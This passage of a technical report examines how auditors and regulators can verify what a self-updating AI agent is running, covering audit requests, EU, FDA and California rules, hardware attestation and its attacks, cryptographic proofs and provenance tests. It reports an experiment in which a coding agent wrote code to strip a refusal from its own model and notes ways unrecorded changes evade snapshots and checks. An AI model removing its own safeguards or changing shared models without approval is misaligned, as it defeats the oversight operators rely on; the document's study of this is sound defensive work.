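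To see what else such an update could change, Irregular then planted six invented values in the data available for fine-tuning: an API key (a password that one program uses to call another), an email address, a home address and three other unique strings. According to TechRadar, the updated model could reproduce the key and both addresses without the original data. Deleting a file that contained the API key would therefore not remove the key from the system, and any service that used the shared model might reveal it.

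The other test concerned refusals. The researchers first trained the model to refuse questions about a list of fictional competitors. Then they told the coding agent that the application was refusing too many questions and needed fixing. The model would have refused to supply training examples, so the agent wrote a program that contained the names and generated the examples in a loop. Training on these examples removed the refusal.

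This is weaker evidence than the kelp result, because the instructions included a complaint about refusals, which pointed the agent towards them. The refusal was also a narrow rule that the researchers had just added. Developers train models much more thoroughly to refuse dangerous requests, and the test doesn't show how easily an agent would remove that training by accident. It does show that an agent can get past a refusal in its own model by writing code. An operator might otherwise assume that a model would refuse to help remove its own restrictions.

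A separate signing service, as described earlier, would have detected the new weights if it read them. But the operator might keep one manifest for the application and another for the coding agent, perhaps maintained by different teams. Because the agent made the change while maintaining the application, the change might be entered only in the application's record. The coding agent would then be running on new weights under its old version number. To prevent this, a record needs to list every system that loads a given file.

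Irregular recommends deciding in advance whether an agent may modify the model at all, and requiring that the result be evaluated and approved before it goes into service. Permission to train and permission to deploy can each be reasonable, but an agent with both can change a model that many others rely on without anyone having approved the change.

### What an auditor can still ask for

An auditor who suspects that a record is incomplete has to look for evidence from other sources. The table shows the four practical requests and how far each would reveal a change that the operator had not recorded.

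| Unrecorded change | Rebuild from declared inputs | Snapshot at an unannounced time | Compare running state with manifest | Logs of training jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local fine-tuning | If the rebuilt agent behaves differently | If the new weights are still in place | If the manifest covers every weight file | If the job ran on a logged machine |
| Memory built up in use | If the memory visibly affects the tests | Yes, with an earlier snapshot to compare | If the manifest covers memory | No |
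| Remote tool altered after approval | No, because both agents call the same tool | Only parts stored locally | Only parts stored locally | No |
| Model replaced by its provider | No | No | No | No |
| Copy developed elsewhere | If the declared process gives a different result | Shows new files but not their history | Shows undeclared files but not their history | No |

Rebuilding is the most demanding of these for the operator. For a harness, it means installing the declared files on a clean machine and giving the rebuilt agent and the running one the same tasks. For weights, the auditor can repeat the declared training on the declared data. The resulting weights will rarely match the agent's bit for bit, because graphics chips may add numbers in a different order each time and the rounding differences build up. So the auditor has to compare behaviour, and could miss a small undeclared change.

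Weights that a program edited directly could be easier to rebuild than weights from training. If the operator of a model like Fan and colleagues' keeps the parent file and the editing code, rerunning the code should produce exactly the same child file. A match would confirm how the file was made, but not why the model chose that edit.

Snapshots at unannounced times are good at catching changes that last. Suppose an unrecorded version runs for six hours every night, a quarter of the day. If the auditor takes ten snapshots at random times, the chance that they all miss it is $0.75^{10}$, or about 6%. If the unrecorded version runs for only fifteen minutes a day, that chance rises to about 90%. Snapshots would probably miss a special tool that an agent swaps in for one task and then removes.

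The auditor also needs to take snapshots without warning, because an operator with an hour's notice may supply the approved version instead of the one in use. The same can happen if the agent's own software makes the copy. The auditor needs to keep the snapshots, or at least their hashes, because a single snapshot of memory doesn't show when each note was added.

A copy of the disk can differ from what is running, because files can be replaced after a program loads them, and a program can fetch a tool without saving it. Comparing the running state with the manifest means checking which files each process has loaded, which extra weights are active, which settings are in force and which remote services the agent calls. The operator's own software normally reports this information, so the comparison is only as trustworthy as that software, unless hardware measures the program independently.

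Logs of training jobs are useful because training usually takes noticeable time on expensive chips. An auditor can compare the jobs in the log with the weight changes in the manifests, then check both against electricity use or a cloud provider's bill. The bill is the best of these records because the operator did not write it. MetaClaw trains in the cloud, so an auditor who searched only the user's machine would find no training job.

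Some weight edits don't require a training job. The Rio Times reports that in Fan and colleagues' sessions, the training tools were switched off and the model could run itself up to 20 times to test an edit. The loop took a few hours on one graphics chip. In a chip-use log, this would look much like a model answering questions. An auditor should therefore ask for a log of every program that wrote to a weight file, including programs that nobody labelled as training.

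None of the four requests helps when a provider replaces a remote model. The auditor would need evidence from the provider's machines or a statistical comparison of the model's answers before and after the change.

### Which changes the law counts

Most of these methods depend on the operator's cooperation, so it matters which changes the law requires someone to disclose or re-evaluate. Lawmakers have mostly written rules for products that change occasionally, when their maker decides to change them, and those rules are a poor fit for an agent that changes a little every day.

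#### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants. Before selling such a system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. A *substantial modification* requires a new assessment. Article 3(23) defines this as a change made after the system goes on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

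Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. A change to such a system does not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined the change and its effect on performance in advance and described both in the technical documentation. The exception was probably written for narrower systems, such as a model that adjusts its predictions as new data arrive.

A recruitment agent might rewrite its prompt each night and learn from the day's applications. If its error rate for one group of applicants rises by 0.05 percentage points a day, no single night's change looks substantial, but after a year the rise is about 18 points. Whether the provider treats this as a substantial change depends on whether it compares each version with the previous day's or with the version that passed the assessment. Comparing it with the assessed version is the safer reading, because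 that is the version someone checked for compliance.

The provider could try to use the exception by listing the parts that the agent may edit, the tests that every new version must pass and the limits on its performance. A statement that the agent may improve any part of itself would hardly count as determining a change in advance. Even a careful plan covers only changes that go through the tests, so it would not cover an unrecorded change.

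Under Article 25, a company that substantially modifies another provider's high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. If a company's maintenance agent retrained the model in a recruitment system, as in Irregular's experiment, the company would probably be responsible even though none of its staff had chosen to retrain it.

None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. According to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026), the law moved the start date for recruitment and similar uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The start date for AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts is now 2 August 2028. European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, a timeline updated in October 2026, therefore gives 2028 as the year the Act is expected to take full effect.

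Older systems get a further exemption. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, with stricter treatment for systems meant for public authorities. The amending law's recitals call for judging this for each type and model. An operator who installs a self-updating agent in November 2027 would have good reason to describe every later change as small, and nobody could disprove that without a snapshot of the agent from the day the rules begin to apply.

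#### General-purpose models

Separate rules require providers of general-purpose models to document how they made a model and publish a summary of its training data. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, as Legal 500 notes. A company that modifies such a model may become a provider itself. Under a rough test in the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

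If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is $10^{25}$ operations for models that the Act treats as posing systemic risk and $10^{23}$ for others. The new provider's duties cover only the modification.

A chip that performs $10^{15}$ operations a second does about $1.4 \times 10^{19}$ in four hours. If an agent updated itself by training on that chip for four hours every night, and the Commission added all the nights together, it would take more than six years to pass even the lower figure, a third of $10^{23}$.

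The amount of computation is also a poor measure of what changed, because a direct edit like the one Fan and colleagues' model made can raise a score without any training. The Rio Times reports that Fan and colleagues want a person to approve every model that edits itself, a far stricter standard than the Commission's. Each of their sessions started from the original weights, so they don't show what would happen if a model built each night's edit on the last.

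#### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed system for approving changes in advance. Since December 2022, the law has let it authorise a *predetermined change control plan* along with a medical device. The maker can then make the planned changes without a new application. Under guidance the FDA completed in December 2024, a plan for AI software should describe the changes, explain how the maker will develop and test each one, and assess the benefits and risks.

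The guidance allows for automatic updates and for versions that adapt to a single hospital, so even a device that adjusts an alarm threshold every night could qualify if each new setting passed the agreed tests. But the FDA recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific changes that the maker can verify, and the maker can't list those changes in advance if an agent decides for itself what to rewrite. A change outside the plan needs a new application if it could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, so the maker would have to restrict the agent to a few permitted edits or decide every night whether to apply.

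#### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers models that took more than $10^{26}$ operations to train. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new model of this kind or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law does not define "substantially modified", but it requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to explain, in a published safety framework, how they decide when a modification is large enough to require a report.

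This could suit a model that changes daily, if the developer compared each version with the last one it reported on. But a developer could also assess each update separately and never publish another report. Because the law concerns the model, a rewritten harness may not count as a modification, even if it improves the agent as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine's did.

SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so an agent that rewrites itself inside the developer's company would not trigger a report either. Large developers must send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. An agent that updates itself every night would go through about ninety versions between summaries.

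## Proving what ran with hardware and cryptography

A regulator still has to decide whether to believe the reports that the law requires from an operator. Two methods give evidence that doesn't rest on the operator's word. A processor can measure the software it loads and sign the result with a key that the operator shouldn't be able to reach. Alternatively, the operator can supply a mathematical proof that particular weights produced a particular answer. The hardware method takes far less computation, but an operator with access to the machine may be able to forge the result.

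### How a machine shows what it has loaded

A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a protected part of a processor that shields a program from everything else on the machine, including the operating system. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) explains that a TEE can stop a cloud provider from seeing what a customer computes and can sign a statement that it ran the code the customer wanted. Checking that statement from a distance is called *remote attestation*.

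Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, the IETF's description of how remote attestation works, divide the job into three roles. The *attester* is the machine that produces evidence about itself, the *verifier* judges that evidence, and the *relying party* acts on the verdict. One of their examples is a healthcare system that refuses to send records to any machine that isn't known to be in a good state. Suppose a hospital applies this rule to an AI agent that needs to read patient files:

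1. The machine starts from code that is built into its hardware and very hard to change. That code hashes the next program before starting it, and that program hashes the one after it. No program has to vouch for itself.
2. The verifier sends the machine a random number.
3. The processor signs the hashes and the random number with a key rooted in the chip. The chip maker's certificates show that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
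4. The verifier checks the signature, the certificates and the random number, then compares the hashes with a list of approved values.
5. The hospital receives the verdict and decides whether to send the files.

The random number stops the machine from reusing an old answer. RFC 9334 allows one organisation to fill several roles, so the agent's operator can also be the verifier. In that case, the hospital must again rely on the operator's word.

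A match shows only that the software is what the verifier expected. If the approved software contains a function for exporting patient files, the attested copy contains it too.

### Why a launch measurement goes out of date

In the earlier example, an agent rewrote its system prompt overnight. The machine measured the agent when it started on Monday evening, and the prompt's hash was 3b90. By Tuesday morning the hash was c7d2. If the hospital then asks for a new attestation, the chip signs a new random number together with Monday's measurement. The signature is valid, but the measurement still contains the hash of the old prompt.

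Ordinary servers rarely have this problem, because their software changes when somebody installs an update and restarts the machine, and the restart triggers a new measurement of everything. A self-updating agent may read its prompt from a file at the start of each task, so a change to the prompt takes effect without a restart.

**Read-only code.** The operator can put the software in a fixed image that nothing can alter while it runs. NVIDIA's guidance for model providers, *Workload and Model Lifecycle*, describes an image that contains the model server and its startup code, leaves out unnecessary packages and disables interactive administration. A measurement of those files then stays correct for as long as the image runs. But an agent that rewrites its own harness must keep the harness in writable storage, so this remedy covers only the parts that don't change.

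**Attestation at each update.** The agent can submit its changes to a separate service, which builds a new image and restarts the protected environment from it. The machine must then pass attestation before it gets its passwords back. This works well for nightly updates but not for updates every few minutes.

DigiCert, which sells digital certificates, instead recommends in its slides that attestation run at startup and then on a regular schedule. It also warns that a failed check shouldn't shut down an MRI scanner with a patient inside, so the operator needs a safe fallback. Like unannounced snapshots, scheduled checks can miss a temporary change, and they achieve nothing if each one repeats the launch measurement.

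**Measuring prompts, tools and memory as they change.** Some protected hardware has a register that software can add to but can't set to a value of its choice. When a file with hash $h_k$ changes, the register's value becomes

$$r_k = H(r_{k-1}, h_k)$$

where $r_{k-1}$ is the value before. The machine sends the verifier its list of changes along with the signed register. The verifier repeats the calculation, and if the list leaves out a change, the final values don't match. As with chained manifests, a change stays visible even if the agent later undoes it.

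The chip doesn't monitor the files itself, though. RFC 9334 notes that a Trusted Platform Module, a common security chip with registers of this kind, relies on another component to send it measurements. If the agent can change a file without going through that component, the register stays the same. The component therefore belongs in the read-only image, where it can control every write to the agent's prompt, tools and memory.

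A harder problem is that the verifier needs an approved value to compare with, and nobody can approve a prompt before the agent has written it. A person could approve each version afterwards, but that would slow the agent down. The verifier could instead check that each new hash has a receipt from a transparency log. This would show that the operator registered the running version, which a signed manifest alone can't show.

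These measurements cover only what runs on the machine, so if the agent calls a model through another company's API, the hospital needs a separate attestation from that company.

### TRACE and Weight Custody Manifests

Two specifications from 2026 apply attestation to AI. Both come from OPAQUE, which sells software for running AI inside TEEs, and most public information about them is OPAQUE's account of its own design. That account is much stronger evidence of what the designers intended than of whether the systems are secure.

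TRACE, short for Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence, is a format for a signed record of what an agent ran and did. OPAQUE introduced it in June 2026 and developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. On 25 August the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, announced that it would take over the specification's governance. The sample record in *TRACE v0.1* contains:

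- the model's name and version, with a hash of its weights
- the type of protected hardware and the measurement it made
- a hash of the policy that applied, and whether the system was enforcing it
- how sensitive the data was
- a hash of the agent's tool calls, and how many there were
- where the software was built, with its SLSA level
- the verifier's verdict and a link to an entry in a public log

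The sample has no separate field for a system prompt, skills or memory. Unless the operator includes the prompt in the measured software or the policy files, a self-updating agent could change a great deal without changing any field that identifies it. The tool-call field shows what the agent asked its tools to do, but not what code the tools ran.

The weights field in the sample gives a hash for one of Anthropic's Claude models. But an agent that uses Claude through an API has no weight file to hash, so the record could only repeat a value somebody else supplied.

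OPAQUE has a companion format that covers more of the agent. According to agentrust-io's *Agent Manifest SDK*, it anchors ten artifacts that define an agent at deployment. Judging by that description, the record is made at launch, and the operator would need a new one after every self-update.

It is hard to tell how many organisations use TRACE. The Linux Foundation reports nearly 135,000 downloads of the software library in ten weeks, but download counts usually include automated systems that fetch the same package repeatedly. The announcement quotes endorsements from AMD, Intel and the Technology Innovation Institute but does not identify any organisation that relies on TRACE records. The statements of 25 August also named the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, as host of the technical work. Infosecurity Magazine later learned that the Linux Foundation and OPAQUE had removed every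 mention of the coalition.

A *Weight Custody Manifest* lets a company send valuable weights to a customer's machines and still control what runs them. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes it as a developer preview. The weights travel encrypted, and the manifest identifies them and lists the serving software and hardware that may have the decryption key. The model's builder and the custodian, who runs the key service, both sign the manifest. The service releases the key only after the customer's machine passes attestation, and encrypts it so that only the attested program can read it.

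Imran Siddique of OPAQUE demonstrated the rule in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. He requested a key with the approved measurement and got it, then changed the measurement and was refused. An agent that rewrote its serving software and restarted would lose access to its own weights in the same way. But an agent that edited only its prompt, or altered the weights after decrypting them, would already have the key. The specification requires the machine to renew its permission regularly, and to stop serving and erase the key if the permission lapses. Renewal would detect such an edit only if the changed part were measured again.

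Siddique's demonstration used invented attestation evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 public tests also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic checks on graphics chips, so they test the logic of the rules. OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. Neither Help Net Security nor the Agentic AI Foundation names anyone who has adopted the manifests.

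### Attacks on protected processors

Attestation depends on keeping the chip's signing key out of the operator's reach. Since 2025, researchers have shown several times that someone with physical access to the machine can get the key. The Hacker News (2025) reports that two attacks that autumn, Battering RAM and WireTap, worked on servers with an older type of memory, and that a third, TEE.fail, worked on the current type within weeks.

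In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues monitored the encrypted traffic between the processor and its memory with equipment that cost less than $1,000. Earlier work had estimated the price of such a setup at about $170,000. They recovered an attestation key from an Intel machine with a fully up-to-date status, and could then sign false reports about any machine. They also used evidence from a different computer to pass NVIDIA's attestation while running AI workloads without any protection.

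Intel and AMD regard these attacks as out of scope, because they expect server TEEs to sit in data centres whose owners keep intruders out. Chuang and colleagues reply that many people use TEEs because they don't trust the owner. Intel has indicated that a software update can't fix the memory encryption in current chips.

Some attacks don't require physical access to the machine. Tom's Hardware describes Fabricked, an attack on AMD server chips that researchers presented at the 2026 USENIX Security conference. A dishonest cloud host could use it to read and change a customer's protected memory and to forge attestation reports. The attack worked every time.

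A genuine report can also come from the wrong machine. Researchers at TU Dresden found a flaw in one method of tying an attestation to a network connection. Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, stresses that the flaw did not affect the hardware's root of trust. He is an executive at Anjuna, which sells a competing method, but his distinction between the method and the hardware is fair.

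How much this matters depends on whom the relying party is trying to check. A valid attestation still helps rule out honest mistakes and tampering by the agent, which normally can't open the server and attach equipment to it, though an agent that controlled the host could try a software attack like Fabricked. It is weak evidence against tampering by a determined operator who keeps the machine in its own building, because a signature made with a stolen key looks exactly like one made by the chip.

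Some users of TEEs now accept attestations only from machines they can confirm are in a secure cloud, or only from chips on a set list. This probably helps a lot, but it means they must trust the cloud company again.

### Proving that particular weights produced an answer

A cryptographic proof doesn't need a trusted chip. The operator first publishes a *commitment* to the weights. Like a hash, this is a short string that fixes the contents, but it also lets the operator prove facts about them later. With each answer, the operator supplies a proof that the committed weights turn this input into this output. The proof is *zero-knowledge* if it reveals nothing else about the weights.

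Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe the main techniques. Most of a language model's work is matrix multiplication, in which every number in the result is a sum of many products. A protocol called *sumcheck* lets a checker confirm a sum without adding it up. Suppose the operator claims that

$$\sum_{x_1, \dots, x_n \in \{0,1\}} g(x_1, \dots, x_n) = v$$

where $g$ is a polynomial whose values are the $2^n$ terms. The operator sends a polynomial $s_1(X)$, which should be the sum over every variable except the first. The checker tests whether $s_1(0) + s_1(1) = v$, picks a random number $r_1$, and asks the operator to justify the value $s_1(r_1)$ in the same way using the next variable. After $n$ rounds, all that remains is the value of $g$ at one random point, which the checker can test against the commitments.

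If the claimed sum $v$ is false, the operator has to send a false polynomial in the first round. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a few points, so the random number almost always leaves the operator with another false claim, and the last one fails the final check. A sum of 4,096 terms takes 12 rounds. For operations that aren't sums of products, the operator shows that each input-output pair appears in a table fixed in advance.

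Producing the proof takes a lot of computation because it has to account for every intermediate number in the calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual overhead at 1,000 times the original computation or more. Newer systems have much lower overhead. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports 41 to 50 times for a model with 32 billion parameters, and compares its system with FlashProve, which Anthropic developed at about the same time.

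| | zkLLM (2024) | Sable (2026) | FlashProve (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 13 billion parameters | 32 billion | 400.7 billion, of which each token uses about 16 billion |
| What one proof covers | One pass over 2,048 tokens | A whole sequence, such as 4,096 tokens | By default, the next token after a window of 1,024 |
| Proving time on one graphics chip | 803 seconds | 92.5 seconds | About 9 seconds per window, in batches of 24 |
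| Size of a proof | Under 0.2 MB | About 141 MB | About 19 MB |
| Hides the weights? | Yes | No | Yes |

FlashProve is fast partly because each proof covers so little. It doesn't check the random choice of words that most chatbots use, and a reply still passes if the operator cuts it short. Sable covers both, but each of its proofs reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model completely. He recommends the current system for open-weight models and for auditors.

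Proofs also require exact arithmetic, but ordinary models use rounded arithmetic whose results vary slightly with the hardware. The operator therefore has to serve a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. Sable's whole-number version of the 32-billion-parameter model gave the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. Because it is a new version of the model, test results for the original don't automatically apply to it.

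For an agent, a proof covers the model's input as well as its weights. The input contains the system prompt and any memories the harness has inserted, so a checker who knows the input can tell whether either has changed. The proof doesn't cover the tool code or what the harness does with the model's answer. A checker also can't tell from the proof whether the agent consulted a different model without producing a proof for it.

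Solberg puts the cost of proving one 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents. If an agent made 500 such requests during a task, proving them all would cost $32 and take nearly 13 hours on one graphics chip. An auditor could afford that for a sample of tasks, and it's already cheap for a few high-stakes decisions, but it's too expensive for every routine task.

Some checks need less computation but give less certainty. In Anchuri and colleagues' method, the operator commits to all the intermediate values of a calculation, and the checker follows a few random paths back from the output to the input, checking the arithmetic at each step. This takes milliseconds. The method is designed to catch an operator who has substituted a model that behaves very differently, so it may well miss a small self-update. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) offers a compromise, using full cryptographic proofs for a random selection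 of the model's layers, and reports one trial on a model with 70 billion parameters.

Two competing servers can also run the same request. If their answers differ, a referee repeatedly halves the calculation to find the first step where they disagree, then checks only that step. A calculation with a billion steps needs about 30 rounds of halving. At least one server has to be honest, and both need the weights, which rules the method out for most closed models.

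### Proving how the weights came about

Proving that a given training run produced the weights is harder still. Training is long and often random, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out, and a proof has to cover every step. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider it impractical to prove the whole training of a large language model with current techniques. They cite Kaizen, a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image classifier far smaller than today's language models.

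Proving fine-tuning is within reach, especially with LoRA, the method MetaClaw uses, because most of the weights stay fixed. Xia and colleagues report that the proof system VeriLoRA takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove one step for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. If an agent trained for 1,000 steps every night, VeriLoRA would need 34 to 69 hours on one chip to prove each night's training, so it would fall further behind every day. Another system, VFT, takes 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four chips, or five to nine hours a night. It could keep up, though its developers did not report the size of the model.

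An unbroken series of these proofs would establish each model's descent by tying its weights to its parent's. This would rule out unrecorded training in between, such as a month on another machine. It wouldn't show that the training data were harmless, or how many other children the operator trained and discarded.

In Liang and colleagues' system, the developer commits to the finished weights, an auditor then chooses a test, and the developer proves the model's score. This is evidence of what a version can do, but the proof does not cover training, so it does not show where the version came from. For a model with 13 billion parameters and a text of 512 tokens, proving the parts of the calculation that the researchers measured took 131 seconds.

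### Proof-of-learning and how to forge it

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed a much cheaper way to show that somebody really trained a model. The trainer keeps the training data, saves the weights at regular intervals as $W_0, W_k, W_{2k}, \dots, W_T$, and notes which data went into each interval. A verifier picks some of the intervals, repeats the training from the saved weights at the start of each, and compares the result $W'_{t+k}$ with the next saved weights. An interval passes if

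$$\lVert W'_{t+k} - W_{t+k} \rVert \le \delta$$

Repeating a twentieth of the intervals takes about a twentieth of the original training compute. The tolerance $\delta$ is necessary because honest reruns differ slightly. The method's security rests on the economic argument that forging a log should take at least as much compute as doing the training.

Two papers soon undermined that argument. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) objected that the original paper hadn't proved it, and presented new forgeries. In most of the tested settings, these took fewer resources than existing forgeries and matched more closely when the verifier repeated the training. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) found that a verifier could defeat many earlier forgeries by changing its settings, then introduced forgeries that worked across settings and took far fewer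 resources. It concluded that building a provably robust version requires a better understanding of how training works.

The tolerance is the weak point. A verifier has to accept small mismatches from honest trainers, so a forger only needs to invent a sequence of checkpoints with mismatches just as small. There is no known general test for whether real training would have produced that sequence.

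A self-updating agent's training runs may be short enough for an auditor to repeat in full. The auditor then doesn't have to choose which intervals to check, but still has to allow some tolerance when comparing results. The log is still worth keeping because it makes honest mistakes easy to find, but an auditor shouldn't treat a passing check as proof of descent when the operator had a reason to cheat.

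### The methods compared

| Method | What it proves | Whom or what one must still trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation at launch | Which software the machine loaded when it started | The chip maker, the verifier, and everyone with access to the machine | Protected hardware, but little extra running time |
| Attestation with every change measured | Which measured files have changed since launch, and in what order | The same, and the component that measures the changes | The same, plus a growing list of changes to register or approve |
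| Cryptographic proof of an answer | The committed weights turned this input into this output | The mathematics, the proof software, and the source of the commitment | 41 to 50 times the original computation for a 32-billion-parameter model |
| Sampled check of an answer | A very different model probably didn't produce it | Statistical assumptions about how models differ, and the source of the commitment | Milliseconds |
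| Two competing servers | Which of two conflicting answers is correct | At least one of the servers, and the referee | At least twice the original computation |
| Cryptographic proof of fine-tuning | This procedure and these data turned the parent's weights into the child's | The same as for a proof of an answer | 17 to 249 seconds per training step in published tests |
| Proof-of-learning | The saved weights roughly fit the logged data | The trainer, since cheap forgeries exist | Storage for the saved weights, and a rerun of part of the training |

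## Testing ancestry when there is no trustworthy record

Attestation and cryptographic proofs help only if the operator set them up in advance. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing model files, the field that names a model's parent is optional and nobody checks it. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) report in *modelDNA* that more than 60% of the models there name no parent. Without a trustworthy record, an auditor has to look for signs of ancestry in the model or agent itself. An agent's weights and harness may come from different sources, so each needs its own test.

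### Comparing a suspect's answers with its supposed parent's

Fine-tuning usually changes only part of a model's behaviour, so a fine-tuned model should often give the same answers as its parent. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, turned this idea into a statistical test for anyone who can send prompts to the models:

1. The tester picks $T$ short random pieces of text, leaving out any with an obvious next word.
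2. The suspect $g$ and the supposed parent $f$ each add one token to every piece. The share of prompts on which they choose the same token is their similarity, $\mu$.
3. The tester measures the suspect's similarity to each of several control models in the same way, which gives $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_m$. The controls do similar work to $f$ but can't be ancestors of $g$.
4. For each control, the null hypothesis is $\mu \le \mu_i$, meaning that the suspect is no closer to its supposed parent than to that control. The tester declares descent only after rejecting all of these hypotheses, with a correction that keeps the overall risk of a chance error at 5%.

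The controls are necessary because no fixed level of agreement proves descent. Suppose the suspect model agrees with its supposed parent on 620 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 540. If the true rates were equal, a gap that large would appear by chance about once in 7,000 tests. This probability, called the p-value, is not the probability that the models are unrelated.

Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90–95% of its positive results were correct (precision), and it found 80–90% of the real descendants (recall). Both figures depend on good controls. With only four controls chosen at random, precision fell to 55% in a collection of general-purpose models and below 10% in a more varied collection.

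Adding prompts raised recall but lowered precision, which is unusual for a statistical test. A gap of two percentage points between parent and control could easily be chance with 1,000 prompts but would be clearly significant with 10,000. The gap would then be real, but it might exist because the two models learned from similar data.

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, compare two models from Pythia, a family of research models, that were trained separately on two versions of the same dataset. The two agreed on 79.8% of prompts, but one of them agreed with a fine-tuned version of itself on only 77.1%. The test would have wrongly classified the two as related, with a p-value of about 0.00001. This was a hard case for the test because the prompts came from the dataset itself, which probably raised the agreement.

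The way an operator serves the suspect model also affects the test's accuracy. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) applied the 2025 test to 770 pairs of models and measured its AUC, the chance that a related pair scores higher than an unrelated one. An AUC of 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The test achieved only 0.556 when some models received bare text and others received the same text in chat formatting, because the difference in formatting obscured the similarity between related models. When every model received bare text, the AUC was 0.988. An auditor who tests a commercial chatbot usually can't remove the formatting.

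Stemma, the method the paper is named after, avoids most of this problem by asking multiple-choice questions. It starts from 3,000 public exam questions and keeps 40 on which the supposed parent confidently picks the same wrong answer whatever the order of the options. It also drops questions on which an unrelated model tends to make the same mistake. Shared errors are better evidence of ancestry than shared correct answers, since any two good models will agree on many facts. Scholars trace copies of old manuscripts in much the same way. In one example, a fine-tuned model repeated 39 of its parent's 40 wrong answers, while an unrelated model from the same company repeated 10.

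On the 770 pairs, Stemma's AUC was 0.967. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of unrelated pairs, it found 87.8% of the related ones. This is good, but many of its flags would still be wrong when descendants are rare. If an auditor screened 1,000 models and ten were real descendants, Stemma would find about nine of them and wrongly flag about ten others.

### Comparing the weights

An auditor who has both sets of weights can get much stronger evidence. The test in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that each layer of a model contains thousands of small computing units in an arbitrary order. Training starts from random numbers, so if two models started separately, unit 517 in one should resemble unit 517 in the other no more than it resembles any other unit. Fine-tuning alters the units but keeps them in the same order.

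The test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, then measures how closely the pairing follows the units' original numbering. If the models are unrelated, every pairing is equally likely, so the test can give an exact p-value. This holds whatever data the models were trained on, so the test avoids the problem seen with the two Pythia models. Zhu and colleagues trained two models with the same design, method and data but different random starting numbers, and the test found no relation between them.

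The test was then applied to 21 public models with the same architecture as Llama 7B, a widely copied model from Meta, and it identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible ones. These included Llemma and its parent, Llama 2, even though Llemma had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as were used to train Llama 2. The test also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Llama 2-70B, with the smallest p-value that the software could represent.

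A copier who disguises the weights can defeat the exact version of the test. Zhu and colleagues offer a second version that withstood the disguises they tried and works on models of different sizes, though its p-values are approximate. It can also compare individual layers, and it showed which layers of Llama 3.1-8B had gone into Llama 3.2-3B. That could help when an agent replaces part of its own model and keeps the rest.

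### Traces of the training order

A developer who suspects that another model is a copy of theirs often can't see its weights. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that the developer can instead test for traces of the order in which the original model was trained on its data. Only the original training run should have left these traces. Models retain text from late in training slightly better than earlier text, and some of this difference survives later training.

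To run the test, the developer takes a sample of the original training texts and measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each one. The developer then checks whether these probabilities rise with the text's position in the training run. If the developer shuffled the data, as is usual, an unrelated model would show this pattern only by chance, even if it learned from the same texts. The correlation is typically only between 0.001 and 0.1, but a large enough sample clearly distinguishes it from chance.

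The p-value was at most $10^{-8}$ for all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The test did not detect the three Pythia descendants with the weakest results, which had also become much worse at predicting ordinary text.

The test also found a mistake in a public record. A model named pythia-2.8b-deduped, which researchers often use to study training, showed no trace of the order of the deduplicated dataset. It matched the order of the other version of the dataset, with a p-value of about $10^{-60}$, probably because somebody had mislabelled the file.

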